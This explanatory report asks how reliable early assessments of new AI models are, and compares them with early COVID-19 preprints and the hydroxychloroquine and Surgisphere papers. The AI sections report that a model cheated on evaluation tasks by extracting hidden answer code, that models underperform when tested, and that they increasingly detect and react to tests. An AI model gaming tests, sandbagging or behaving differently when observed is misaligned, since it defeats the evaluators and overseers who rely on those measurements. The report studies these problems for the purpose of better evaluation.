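# How Reliable Are Quick Assessments of New AI Models? Evidence from Pandemic Science and Recent Releases

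## Quick assessments of new AI models and the comparison with pandemic science

A quick assessment of an AI model is a public judgment of what the model can do, or what harm it could cause, made within hours to a few weeks of its release or announcement. Most of these models are large language models, programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The company that builds a model usually publishes the first assessment. Users, testing firms, nonprofit evaluators and government institutes follow, and academic researchers come last.

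Businesses use quick assessments to choose which model to buy, and investors use them to decide where to move money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by over 100 independent experts, adds that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on test results. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may entrench a bad policy but waiting for firm evidence may leave the public exposed. Another drawback of waiting is that the models keep changing. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. Evaluators had ten to twelve weeks to assess each of the first two versions before its successor arrived.

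### What appears after a release

On November 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 together with Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. As usual, the developer's announcement came first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave the price, the speed gain and a list of achievements from pre-release testing, including solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes. A developer has complete access to its own model, can test it for as long as its schedule allows, and decides which results to show.

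That choice can change the numbers a good deal, as the AI safety researcher Chan explained in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* in July 2024. One of his examples is MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. OpenAI announced its model GPT-4o with an MMLU score of 88.7%. It had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering, but compared the result with rivals' scores obtained without that prompting. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Chan thinks specific claims in announcements are almost always correct, but the headlines are often misleading.

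Developers release a system card with the announcement, a long document that describes their tests of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, covers help with chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, hacking skill and the strength of the safeguards. A card may also contain outside work. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems handle long and difficult tasks, contributed a summary to the Mythos 5.2 card, and METR (2026) published it on release day. The observations dated from September 23, almost seven weeks earlier. METR had tested an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model from one point in its training) through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

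Users' first impressions arrive within hours and accumulate over the next week, based on the released product and whatever time users can spare. By November 11 the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, had read the system card and disputed Anthropic's decision that the model did not cross one of the company's autonomy thresholds. Five days later Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that the model stood out on difficult, complex or long tasks but was not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Many users rely on a "vibe check", an informal trial with a few favourite questions. The programmer Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, doubts that such trials reveal much about practical work. He thinks it is better to give a model the problems one is already working on, but this is slow because the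 tester has to do the work too in order to judge the answer.

Leaderboards, the public tables that rank models, change in the same few days. Some rank models by visitors' votes between two unnamed answers, others by benchmark scores. A score may come from the model's developer or from an independent run by an outside firm. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports one such independent run, in which the firm ranked the model first of 74, with 65 points on its index against a median of 40 for comparable models. The score was public by November 11, when the developer O’Shei (2026) wrote about it in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. He pointed out that at its "max" setting the model needed about 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, which he thought suited overnight work but ruled out interactive use. So the top rank and Mowshowitz's lukewarm verdict on everyday use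 can both be right.

Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, focus on dangerous abilities. *How good is Mythos?* (2026) describes one of the British institute's tests, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Developers often give the institutes access to models before release, but only briefly. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists three working days of access to Claude Opus 4.6 for the British institute and eight days to Opus 4.5. An AI model compiled that list from public documents, and a person spot-checked it. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

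The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that the developer may change the model so much in those weeks that the evaluators end up describing a version that nobody will use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions more mundane obstacles, such as interface faults that show up only after hours of testing, tight limits on the number of requests, and providers that swap in a weaker model without notice when their servers are busy.

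Academic studies take longest. Most go through peer review, in which a journal asks independent specialists to examine a manuscript before it decides whether to publish. A systematic review takes even longer because researchers search for every study on a question according to a written plan, judge the quality of each and combine the results. These steps mean that the models are often old by the time a study appears. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the study appeared online. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised medical trial, which assigns participants to groups by chance, evaluated a model that had come out 21 months earlier. The median was three months for preprints, which researchers post publicly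 before peer review. Readers often cannot work out a model's age for themselves, since *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers it examined stated when the researchers had run their tests.

### How METR evaluates one model

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes in unusual detail what a single evaluation involves. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. Staff first set up access and learn how the model behaves, which for an unreleased model means dealing with access controls and debugging an unfamiliar interface. They then use a small set of development tasks for elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what the model can do. They pick a scaffold, the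 software that gives the model tools and keeps it going from step to step, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. After that, they run the model on a separate, larger set of test tasks, because a score on tasks used for tuning would partly measure the tuning.

METR gives the model six independent attempts at each test task, about 1,000 runs in all. These should finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and staff have to restart. To catch cheating, staff flag suspicious runs by hand and with language models and keyword searches, then several reviewers check the flagged runs and settle the scores. Staff also check whether the model had a large enough token budget. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not have the capacity to do it for every notable release.

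The search for cheating can decide the result of an assessment. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same scaffold, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted such attempts as failures, its standard practice, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for chance in the data. If someone repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges should contain the true value. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose beyond 270 hours, far outside the interval. The interval accounted for chance variation in tasks and runs, but not for the choice of what to count as success. METR considered none of the figures robust.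 It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the existing state of the art.

METR's assessments for release day often rest on less evidence than this. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks over the same length of time and called the evaluation preliminary. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's ability. It could not, and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so. The problem has probably grown since then. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues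 (2026) describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### The gap between tests and real use

Even an evaluator with unlimited time who made no mistakes might produce a score that is a poor guide to how a model performs outside the test. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap" and trace it to several causes. A model may have seen a benchmark's questions in its training data, so that its score reflects memory. Multiple-choice formats reward shortcuts, and test designers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose system.

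In one study they cite, researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In another, which covered more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

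Bengio and colleagues find that tests often overstate how useful a model will be in practice. Tests may also understate danger, since some models perform below their ability when evaluated, and models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment. Their evidence stops before December 2025, but later findings are consistent with it. Research in METR's *Notes* for November 2026 compared 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) with 36 tests of capability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model took the situation for a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that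 the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers cannot know how much to discount the audit.

### Kinds of error

"Wrong" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies. The examples in this list are invented.

- A reporting error is a mistake in calculating or stating a result: an evaluator writes that a model solved 45 of 60 tasks, or 85%.
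- A design error is a flaw in how someone set up a study or test, so that correct arithmetic still gives a misleading answer: a tester correctly counts 54 right answers out of 60, on questions that the model had seen in training.
- Overreach is a conclusion that goes further than a sound result supports, whether the authors draw it or their readers do: a newspaper takes a high score on short programming exercises as proof that the model can replace a software team.
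- An expired finding was right at the time and no longer describes the current model or the current frontier: in June a minister cites a correct test from January, two versions after the developer fixed the weakness.

Cases of the first kind can be harmless. Two days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic issued corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for those models. Several figures had "Mythos" where they should have had "Fable", and the card gave the wrong effort setting for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark. Overreach is harder to correct because the people who overreach are often not the ones who published the result. In January 2026, a lead author on METR's time-horizon research complained in a METR (2026) post that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

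How much trust a quick assessment deserves, in a pandemic or after a model release, depends on three things that can be measured: how often the main conclusion was wrong, how long an error stood between its publication and its public correction (the correction time), and what people decided in the meantime because of the finding (the influence before correction). A mislabelled figure that stands for two days and changes nobody's plans matters little, but a design error that stands for two weeks may matter a great deal if a government acts on the finding in the first week. The error rate is the hardest of the three to obtain. It can't be estimated from a single notorious mistake, because it requires comparing a whole set of quick findings with better, later answers.

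### Why pandemic science

COVID-19 research is a natural place to look for such a record. In early 2020, doctors and governments needed answers within days to decide on treatments, closures and borders, but there was hardly any data on the virus. The weeks after a major model release are similar in many ways, though the comparison is limited, partly because a drug stays the same from one trial to the next and a model often does not. For COVID-19, there are also many later results to check the early ones against. Journals published revised versions of many preprints, large trials retested the early treatments, and health agencies kept counting cases and deaths after the first estimates for each new variant. Researchers could therefore count how often the early and later answers agreed, whereas careful assessments of AI models tend to arrive after the model is out of date.

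## COVID-19 preprints and their later published versions

The simplest way to check fast research against a later answer is to compare a preprint with the journal article it became. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) identified 556 studies of treatments, lockdowns and other interventions that had come out by mid-August 2020, 61% of which had appeared as preprints. When a journal article followed, the median delay was 76 days, during which readers had only the preprint to rely on.

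### How often conclusions changed

Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, studied the first four months of the pandemic. They collected COVID-19 papers that had been posted on bioRxiv or medRxiv, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine, and published in a journal by April 30, 2020. They added a random sample of papers on other subjects for comparison, for a total of 184 pairs of preprints and published versions. Software could measure how much the wording of each abstract (the paper's summary) had changed, but it often counted moved sentences as changes, and some abstracts with very few altered words had a different conclusion in the published version.

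Four annotators therefore compared the abstracts and graded the changes by meaning. They found a major change, defined as a discrete change in a main conclusion, in 15 of the 87 COVID-19 papers (17.2%) and 7 of the 97 others (7.2%). These counts are small enough that a few papers either way would alter the comparison. More than half of the abstracts had only minor changes, which slightly altered, softened or strengthened a conclusion. In one of the 184 pairs, the journal article contradicted the preprint. The COVID-19 papers changed more even though the median time between preprint and article was only 19 days, compared with 101 for the other papers.

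Oikonomidi and colleagues used a broader definition. They counted a conclusion as changed if it moved between positive, neutral and negative, or if it gained or lost a statement of uncertainty. Conclusions changed in 24% of the 139 studies with more than one version, including successive drafts of a preprint, and in 29% of the 66 studies with both a preprint and a journal article. The most common change, 12 out of 40, was that a positive conclusion gained a statement of uncertainty. For example, a study would count as changed if "the drug is effective" became "the drug might be effective".

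Gehanno, Grosjean and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19*, applied much the same definition to 182 preprints cited in 2020 by COVID-19 articles in four leading medical journals. Of the 124 that had themselves been published in a journal, 18 (15%) had a different conclusion in the published version, and the data had changed in all 18. One study of hospital admissions in New York grew from 4,103 patients to 5,279. Its odds ratio for people over 75, a measure of how much their age raised the odds of admission, fell from 66.8 to 37.9. That is a drop of more than 40%, though age was a strong risk factor in both versions.

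Randomised trials held up better, which is reassuring because doctors sometimes act on their preprints at once. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* that the RECOVERY trial's preprint made the steroid dexamethasone a standard treatment before the journal article came out. They followed 152 trial preprints from 2021, of which 119 had reached a journal by October 2022. In 65 of these 119 pairs (55%), the preprint and the article differed substantially, for example in the outcomes, the analysis or the results. The result for the main outcome differed in 33 pairs, most often because the researchers had changed their statistical method, but the estimates usually moved very little. Only two trials (2%) changed their main conclusion. One changed from no benefit to a benefit after the researchers used a new method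 of analysis. In the other, the researchers found errors in their analysis, withdrew the preprint and later published an article that reported no benefit.

Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, compared the preprint and journal versions of 109 drug trials and found no changed conclusions. For 81 trials, the two versions agreed on every outcome the researchers checked. For nine, a different count of patients or events shifted an estimated effect slightly, and in one trial an effect changed direction.

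Details changed more often than conclusions. Gehanno and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of the preprint and published versions of 67 treatment and prevention studies, in which only 23 pairs (34%) had no discrepancies in the results. Davidson and colleagues cite the same comparison as finding that the two versions were similar in reporting and in spin (distorted interpretation of results), so peer review apparently removed little of the spin.

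*An evaluation of the preprints* (Sterian, Samra and colleagues, 2024) followed 76 preprints from the first four months of the 2022 outbreak of mpox (formerly monkeypox), 60 of which reached a journal within about two years. Numbers changed in 32 of the 60, usually without affecting the conclusions, but three conclusions reversed. In one preprint, a survey in Iraq found people's knowledge of mpox "insufficient". The researchers then dropped a question, changed the scoring and merged two scores into one, and the result became "sufficient". In a study of infection risks, a previous syphilis infection had no association with mpox in the preprint but was a risk factor in the journal article. The third preprint reported that 69% of respondents intended to have fewer sexual partners during the outbreak and 78% intended to have less sex. In the journal article, the figures were 31% and 22%. Each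 new figure is 100 minus the old one, which suggests swapped labels rather than new evidence.

### Why the rates differ

The share of changed conclusions ran from zero to 29%, but the six teams counted different things in different kinds of paper.

| Comparison | Papers | What counted as a changed conclusion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brierley and colleagues | COVID-19 papers of all kinds, to April 2020 | Discrete change in a main conclusion | 17.2% |
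| Oikonomidi and colleagues | COVID-19 intervention studies, to August 2020 | Switch between positive, neutral and negative, or a change in stated uncertainty | 24% (29% for preprint and journal article) |
| Gehanno and colleagues | Preprints cited in four leading journals, 2020 | Much the same | 15% |
| Bai and colleagues | COVID-19 trials posted in 2021 | Switch between benefit and no benefit | 2% |
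| Davidson and colleagues | COVID-19 drug trials, to July 2022 | Change in the overall conclusion | 0% |
| Sterian and colleagues | Mpox studies of many kinds, May to August 2022 | Reversal of a main conclusion | 5% |

Much of the difference between these rates comes from how each study defines a changed conclusion. Counting only outright contradictions, the rate in Brierley's sample falls to one in 184, in line with Bai's two in 119 and Davidson's none in 109. The mpox rate, three in 60, is the highest of the four. Reversals were therefore rare among preprints that reached a journal, but readers who relied on a preprint's exact numbers, or on how confidently it was worded, often had to adjust their views later.

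The type of study probably matters as well. Researchers running a trial normally choose their main outcome before seeing any results, and 76% of the trials in Davidson's sample were on a public register before they began. Survey researchers have more freedom to change their scoring afterwards. All three mpox reversals came from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment.

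The date may also have mattered, since data were scarcest in the first months. But the two later COVID-19 comparisons cover only trials, so they cannot show whether preprints improved over time or trial results had been more stable all along. *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research* adds that research teams sampled preprints from different databases, which also affected which ones they compared.

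Some conclusions changed only because new data came in. Oikonomidi and colleagues describe a small trial of the antiviral combination lopinavir/ritonavir. Its first preprint covered 44 patients, and 24% of those who took the combination had adverse events. Three weeks later, a new version covered 86 patients, and the figure was 35%. The first figure may well have been correct for the patients enrolled by then, so it was closer to an outdated finding than a reporting error, but it was not labelled as preliminary. Davidson and colleagues excluded 13 trials whose preprints gave interim results, which is one reason their rate is so low.

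Many scientists kept citing preprints after newer versions were available. Of the 124 cited preprints that Gehanno and colleagues matched to a journal article, 51 had already appeared in a journal when the citing article came out. In 21 of these, the data or the conclusion had changed. The medRxiv server should link every preprint to its journal article, but the link was missing for 53 of the 124. An outdated figure can therefore stay in use even after a corrected version is published.

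### Errors of arithmetic and errors of design

Comparing versions reveals little about the kinds of mistakes haste produces. Van Aert, Nuijten and colleagues (2023) counted reporting errors directly in *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints*. They paired 533 COVID-19 preprints with 533 on other topics, matching nearly all of the pairs on features such as subject area, month and number of authors. Research assistants extracted about 40,000 statistics that can be checked against other numbers in the same paper, such as a percentage against its fraction, and a program recalculated them.

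The program and a manual check found that 9.1% of the statistics in COVID-19 preprints were inconsistent, compared with 9.4% in the other preprints. Slightly more than half of the papers in each group had at least one inconsistency. The data fitted a model with no difference between the groups about 50 times better than a model with a difference. Both groups wrote during the pandemic, so pressure could in theory have raised both rates, but psychology papers have had a rate of about 10% for years. About one in ten of the inconsistencies that the checkers rechecked came from their own copying errors. The method could not show whether a wrong number affected a paper's conclusion, or detect mistakes that the researchers made while collecting the data.

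Early COVID-19 articles did, however, score lower for study design than earlier articles in the same journals. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo and colleagues, 2021) matched 539 COVID-19 articles from early 2020 with articles of the same design that the same journals had published a year before. The journals had accepted the COVID-19 articles in a median of 13 days, against 110 for the earlier ones. On standard checklists of research method, COVID-19 case series, which describe a group of patients without a comparison group, averaged 3.3 points out of 5, against 4.3 for the earlier ones. Cohort studies, which follow people over time to see who develops an outcome, averaged 5.8 out of 8, against 7.1. The widest gap was in length of follow-up, which was long enough in 57% of the COVID-19 case series and 97% of the earlier ones.

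COVID-19 papers in prestigious journals also tended to have weaker methods than other papers. Quinn, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Following the science?*, examined 165 papers from the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They rated 33% of the COVID-19 papers at low risk of bias, compared with 73% of other papers from the same months. A low risk of bias means that the way a study was designed and run was unlikely to distort its result. Part of the gap could have come from the mix of studies, because only 11% of the COVID-19 papers were randomised trials, compared with 53% of the rest. But the gap remained within each type of study. Among observational studies, 32% of the COVID-19 papers and 61% of the others had a low risk of bias. Among trials, one of the six COVID-19 papers did, as did 46 of the 60 others.

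They also scored how completely each paper described what its authors had done. The COVID-19 papers covered about 72% of the required items and the others 84%, but most of this gap came from the mix of study types. It shrank to three percentage points among trials and six among observational studies, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

These results suggest that haste harmed study design more than arithmetic. Van Aert and colleagues plausibly suggest that researchers in a hurry may have saved time on planning and data collection, which take longer than writing up a study, and reported their results as usual. A finding by Jung and colleagues within the COVID-19 literature supports this explanation. Case series and cohort studies that journals accepted in less than 13 days scored lower than those that took longer, although two other designs showed no such difference.

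However, the effects of haste are hard to separate from those of the disease's novelty. The median follow-up in Quinn's sample was four weeks for COVID-19 papers and 52 weeks for the others. More careful researchers could not have closed that gap, because nobody could have followed COVID-19 patients for a year by April 2020. Some gaps in Jung's sample are harder to excuse. Only 63% of the COVID-19 case–control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who do not, defined the comparison group adequately, against 91% of the earlier ones. Excluding case series, 1.5% of COVID-19 articles calculated in advance how many patients they needed, against 11.5% of earlier ones.

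The measurements also have problems. Time to acceptance measures how fast the journal worked, and the researchers may have worked faster or slower. The scorers could see which papers were about COVID-19, which may have influenced them. The arithmetic results came from preprints and the design scores from journal articles, so the contrast between them compares separate samples.

Firm evidence shows that COVID-19 researchers made no more arithmetic errors than other researchers. It is also fairly clear that their study designs were weaker, and haste was probably one of several causes. Rechecking the arithmetic in a rushed paper will therefore catch the usual number of errors, but is likely to miss the design flaws that are more common in rushed work.

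### Preprints that never reached a journal

Comparisons between preprints and their published versions have to leave out preprints that haven't been published. When Brierley and colleagues stopped collecting data, only 4.0% of COVID-19 preprints had reached a journal. Their 17.2% therefore describes a small group that was published unusually fast, and is little evidence about the other 96%. This was less of a problem in later studies. Oikonomidi and colleagues found that 20% of preprints had reached a journal, and Bai and colleagues, who waited at least nine months after each preprint, found that 78% had. *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* found that 77% of the 1,399 preprints medRxiv received in September 2020 had reached a journal after two years.

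Preprints that never reach a journal may well be worse than the rest. Bai and colleagues found that, at any given time, trials at low risk of bias were about three times as likely to reach a journal as those at high risk, and large trials about twice as likely as small ones. But Davidson and colleagues found that published and unpublished trials had broadly similar characteristics. Sterian and colleagues saw no major difference in quality between published and unpublished mpox preprints, though they could rate only seven of the unpublished ones.

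Two of Bai's 119 published trials changed their conclusion, and another 33 preprints stayed unpublished. The rate of changed conclusions for the whole set would be about 1% if all 33 would have kept their conclusions in a journal, and 23% if none would have. The true rate is presumably much nearer the lower end, but nobody has measured it. The same calculation wouldn't help for Brierley's papers, because almost any rate would be possible.

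### What agreement with a journal article can show

A preprint that matches its journal article word for word can still be wrong. Peer reviewers can ask for clearer tables or more cautious wording, but they cannot add a comparison group that the researchers never recruited. Sterian and colleagues rated 25 mpox preprints and their published versions, and judged most to be low quality in both versions. For all ten observational studies among them, the overall rating was the same before and after peer review. Jung and Quinn also gave low scores to COVID-19 articles that had already passed a journal's checks.

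Reviewers also do not deserve credit for every improvement. Authors revise in response to readers' comments and new data too, and some post a preprint only after a journal has reviewed it. Brierley and colleagues cite a survey in which 86% of bioRxiv authors had posted before they received reviews from their first-choice journal, so a minority had already revised their paper before posting it.

COVID-19 trial reports look less reliable when they are checked against trial registers instead of against their other versions. Researchers should enter a trial's main outcomes in a public register before they know the results, so that they cannot later pick whichever outcome looks best. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* compared trials from the first half of 2020 with their register entries. The main outcomes were consistent with the register in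 only 25% of preprints and 43% of journal articles, partly because a quarter of the preprints and 13% of the articles did not specify a main outcome. If researchers swapped outcomes before they posted the preprint and kept the new ones, comparing the preprint with the published article would not reveal the change.

Other researchers had to test a conclusion on new patients to find out whether it was true. They did so with hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug that had looked promising in limited early data, but randomised trials did not confirm that promise.

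## Hydroxychloroquine and the Surgisphere papers

The early case for hydroxychloroquine rested on laboratory experiments and a few small reports on patients. The most influential report came from Marseille in March 2020. Two months later, a paper using a much larger dataset from a company called Surgisphere linked the drug to higher death rates. Both papers had passed peer review, and health authorities acted on both. The Surgisphere paper was retracted, or formally withdrawn, after two weeks, and the Marseille paper after almost five years.

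### The Marseille study

*Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* (Gautret, Lagier and colleagues, 2020) compared 26 hospital patients in Marseille who were given hydroxychloroquine with 16 untreated patients. Some of the untreated patients had refused the drug or could not safely take it, and others were in hospitals elsewhere in southern France. Six of the treated patients also received azithromycin, an antibiotic. The researchers counted the treatment as successful if a swab from behind the nose tested negative for the virus on day six. By that measure, 70% of the treated patients they analysed had cleared the virus, against 12.5% of the untreated ones. All six patients on both drugs had cleared it, although one tested positive again two days later.

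According to *COVID-19 Research*, the journal received the manuscript on March 16 and accepted it the next day. The article went online on March 20. The retraction notice gives March 20 as the submission date, but the authors' own copy is marked "In Press 17 March 2020", so March 16 is probably right. If so, a patient had to join by March 10 to have a day-six result in the paper, and recruitment had begun only on March 6.

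The two groups were hard to compare because patients were not randomly assigned to them, and the treated patients were 51 years old on average, while the untreated patients were 37. The laboratories may also have tested patients differently. Valérie Giordanengo, a co-author from Nice, later told the journal she believed the Marseille laboratory had used a different testing technique or read the results by different rules. All of the treated patients were in Marseille and some of the untreated ones were not, so a difference between laboratories could have looked like an effect of the drug.

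Gautret and colleagues also left six of the 26 treated patients out of the analysis because they had stopped treatment early. Three had gone into intensive care, one had died, one had left the hospital and one had stopped because of nausea. If all six had counted as failures, 14 of 26 treated patients (54%) would have cleared the virus, still far above 12.5%, so the exclusions cannot explain the whole difference. But they show that the chosen outcome had little to do with recovery, since four treated patients died or needed intensive care and this did not count against the drug.

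Data were also missing for some of the untreated patients. *Hydroxychloroquine and Coronavirus Disease 2019*, a systematic review, points out that five of the 16 had no test result for day six, which exaggerated the number who appeared still infected. It cites a re-analysis that left out patients with missing data and found no difference between the groups on any day from three to six.

The main fault was thus the study's design, because even correct arithmetic on these 36 patients could not isolate the effect of the drug. Gautret and colleagues also overreached. They called their results "so significant and evident" that they had an ethical duty to share them, and recommended that COVID-19 patients take both drugs. But they disclosed the small sample and the six dropouts in the same paper, so a careful reader could have found the worst problems the day it came out.

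### From authorisation to retraction

On March 28, eight days after the article appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine from the national stockpile, but only for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. FDA (2020) described the evidence as "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data in case series" (in vitro means in laboratory dishes).

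FDA (2020) explained the withdrawal of the authorisation in June and listed what the agency had relied on in March, including the Marseille study, laboratory experiments, a brief report on 100 patients in China, and treatment guidelines from countries such as China and Korea. By March, American doctors were also prescribing the drugs widely, and supplies for patients with other diseases were under strain. The agency might well have granted the authorisation without the Marseille study.

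Demand had risen sharply. Greenfield (2024), in *RFK Jr. has accused the FDA of suppressing hydroxychloroquine*, cites official US figures of 1,143 prescriptions in February 2020 and 75,569 in March, though part of that rise may have come before March 20. *Impact of Azithromycin and/or Hydroxychloroquine on Hospital Mortality in COVID-19* reports that doctors in Italy commonly gave the two drugs together because of the Marseille results. By May 22, the US stockpile had sent about 2.4 million week-long courses to state and local authorities.

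Doctors learned very little from all this treatment. The FDA had asked them to report how their patients fared, but by May 26 it had reports on only 1,763 people and no comparison group. By May 6 it had also received 109 reports of serious heart problems, 25 of them fatal. In 75 of the 109 cases, the patient was also taking azithromycin, as Gautret and colleagues had recommended. The FDA could not work out how common such problems were because nobody knew how many people had taken the drugs. Most of the patients in these reports were also taking other medicines that can disturb the heart's rhythm.

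Better evidence arrived in May and June. Without needing new patients, the FDA's pharmacologists re-examined the laboratory papers behind the March decision, which had compared the total amount of drug expected in the lungs with the concentration that stopped the virus in a dish. The pharmacologists argued that only the free drug, the part not bound to tissue, should count, and that by this measure the authorised doses fell well short of the concentration needed. In mid-May, a randomised trial with 150 patients found that those on hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus no faster than the rest, which contradicted the Marseille study on the outcome it had chosen.

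The decisive result came on June 5 from RECOVERY, a large British trial in hospital patients. Of 1,542 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 who received usual care. The estimated risk of death was 11% higher with the drug (95% confidence interval: 2% lower to 26% higher). The trial therefore ruled out any sizeable benefit but left open whether the drug did harm. The FDA revoked its authorisation of the drug on June 15, 79 days after granting it.

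The journal moved much more slowly. ISAC's *Gautret et al investigation* (2020) collects the statements of the International Society of Antimicrobial Chemotherapy, which owns the journal jointly with the publisher Elsevier. On April 3, the society announced that the article did not meet its expected standard. It also defended the peer review, explaining that an associate editor had handled it without the journal's editor-in-chief, who was one of the article's authors.

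In July, the journal published a second review it had commissioned from Frits Rosendaal of Leiden University Medical Center. Rosendaal listed ten serious problems and called the study "nearly if not completely uninformative", as Retraction Watch's *French hydroxychloroquine study has “major methodological shortcomings”* (2020) reported. The society's officers accepted some of the criticism but kept the article in place. They argued that sharing observational data mattered at the height of a pandemic and that scientists should debate the findings openly.

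Elsevier announced the retraction of *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* on December 17, 2024, and Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Hydroxychloroquine contre le Covid* gives the same date. The notice's reasons mostly concern how the study was run and do not include the later trials. The journal could not establish whether the researchers had recruited any patients before getting ethical approval, or whether patients should have given separate consent to azithromycin. Three authors, including Giordanengo, had asked to have their names removed from the paper, and five others disputed the retraction.

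The correction time is therefore two weeks if the society's first criticism counts as a correction, 11 weeks if the RECOVERY result does, and about four years and nine months if only the retraction does. The 11-week figure probably matters most for patients, because that is when regulators had solid grounds to change course. Greenfield quotes the French Society of Pharmacology and Therapeutics, which blamed the study for needless risks to millions of people and "potentially thousands of avoidable deaths". That estimate is hard to check, because many doctors would presumably have tried the drug anyway.

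### The Surgisphere papers

On May 22, 2020, two weeks before the RECOVERY announcement, *The Lancet* published an analysis of what its four authors said were the records of 96,032 COVID-19 patients in 671 hospitals. According to *Antimalarial and cytotoxic drugs on COVID-19 and the cardiovascular burden*, the *Lancet* paper concluded that the drugs had no apparent benefit and were associated with lower survival and more heart problems. The study was observational, so the results might have arisen only because doctors gave the drugs to sicker patients. But it appeared to cover more than 2,000 times as many people as the Marseille study.

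Health authorities reacted within days. The World Health Organization (WHO) temporarily stopped enrolling patients in the hydroxychloroquine group of Solidarity, its international treatment trial. *COVID-19 therapeutics* reports that France's drug regulator barred new participants from French hydroxychloroquine trials but let patients who had started treatment finish it.

Other researchers questioned the data just as quickly. In an open letter dated May 28, more than 100 of them asked for details of the hospitals and for an independent check. One of their objections was that the paper counted more hospital deaths in Australia than the country had recorded in the period. On June 2, *The Lancet* issued an expression of concern, a formal warning that a paper is in doubt. By June 4, the WHO had announced that the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial would continue, because the monitoring committee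 had reviewed the deaths so far and saw no reason to change the protocol. On June 5, three of the paper's four authors retracted it because they could not complete an independent audit of the data. Another paper based on Surgisphere data, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had been retracted the day before.

This failure differed from the one in Marseille. The calculations may have been correct, and the method was common, but nobody outside the company could confirm that the records were genuine. The failure was closest to a design error, because the study relied on data that the researchers could not have audited. A larger sample would not have helped, since the problem affected every record.

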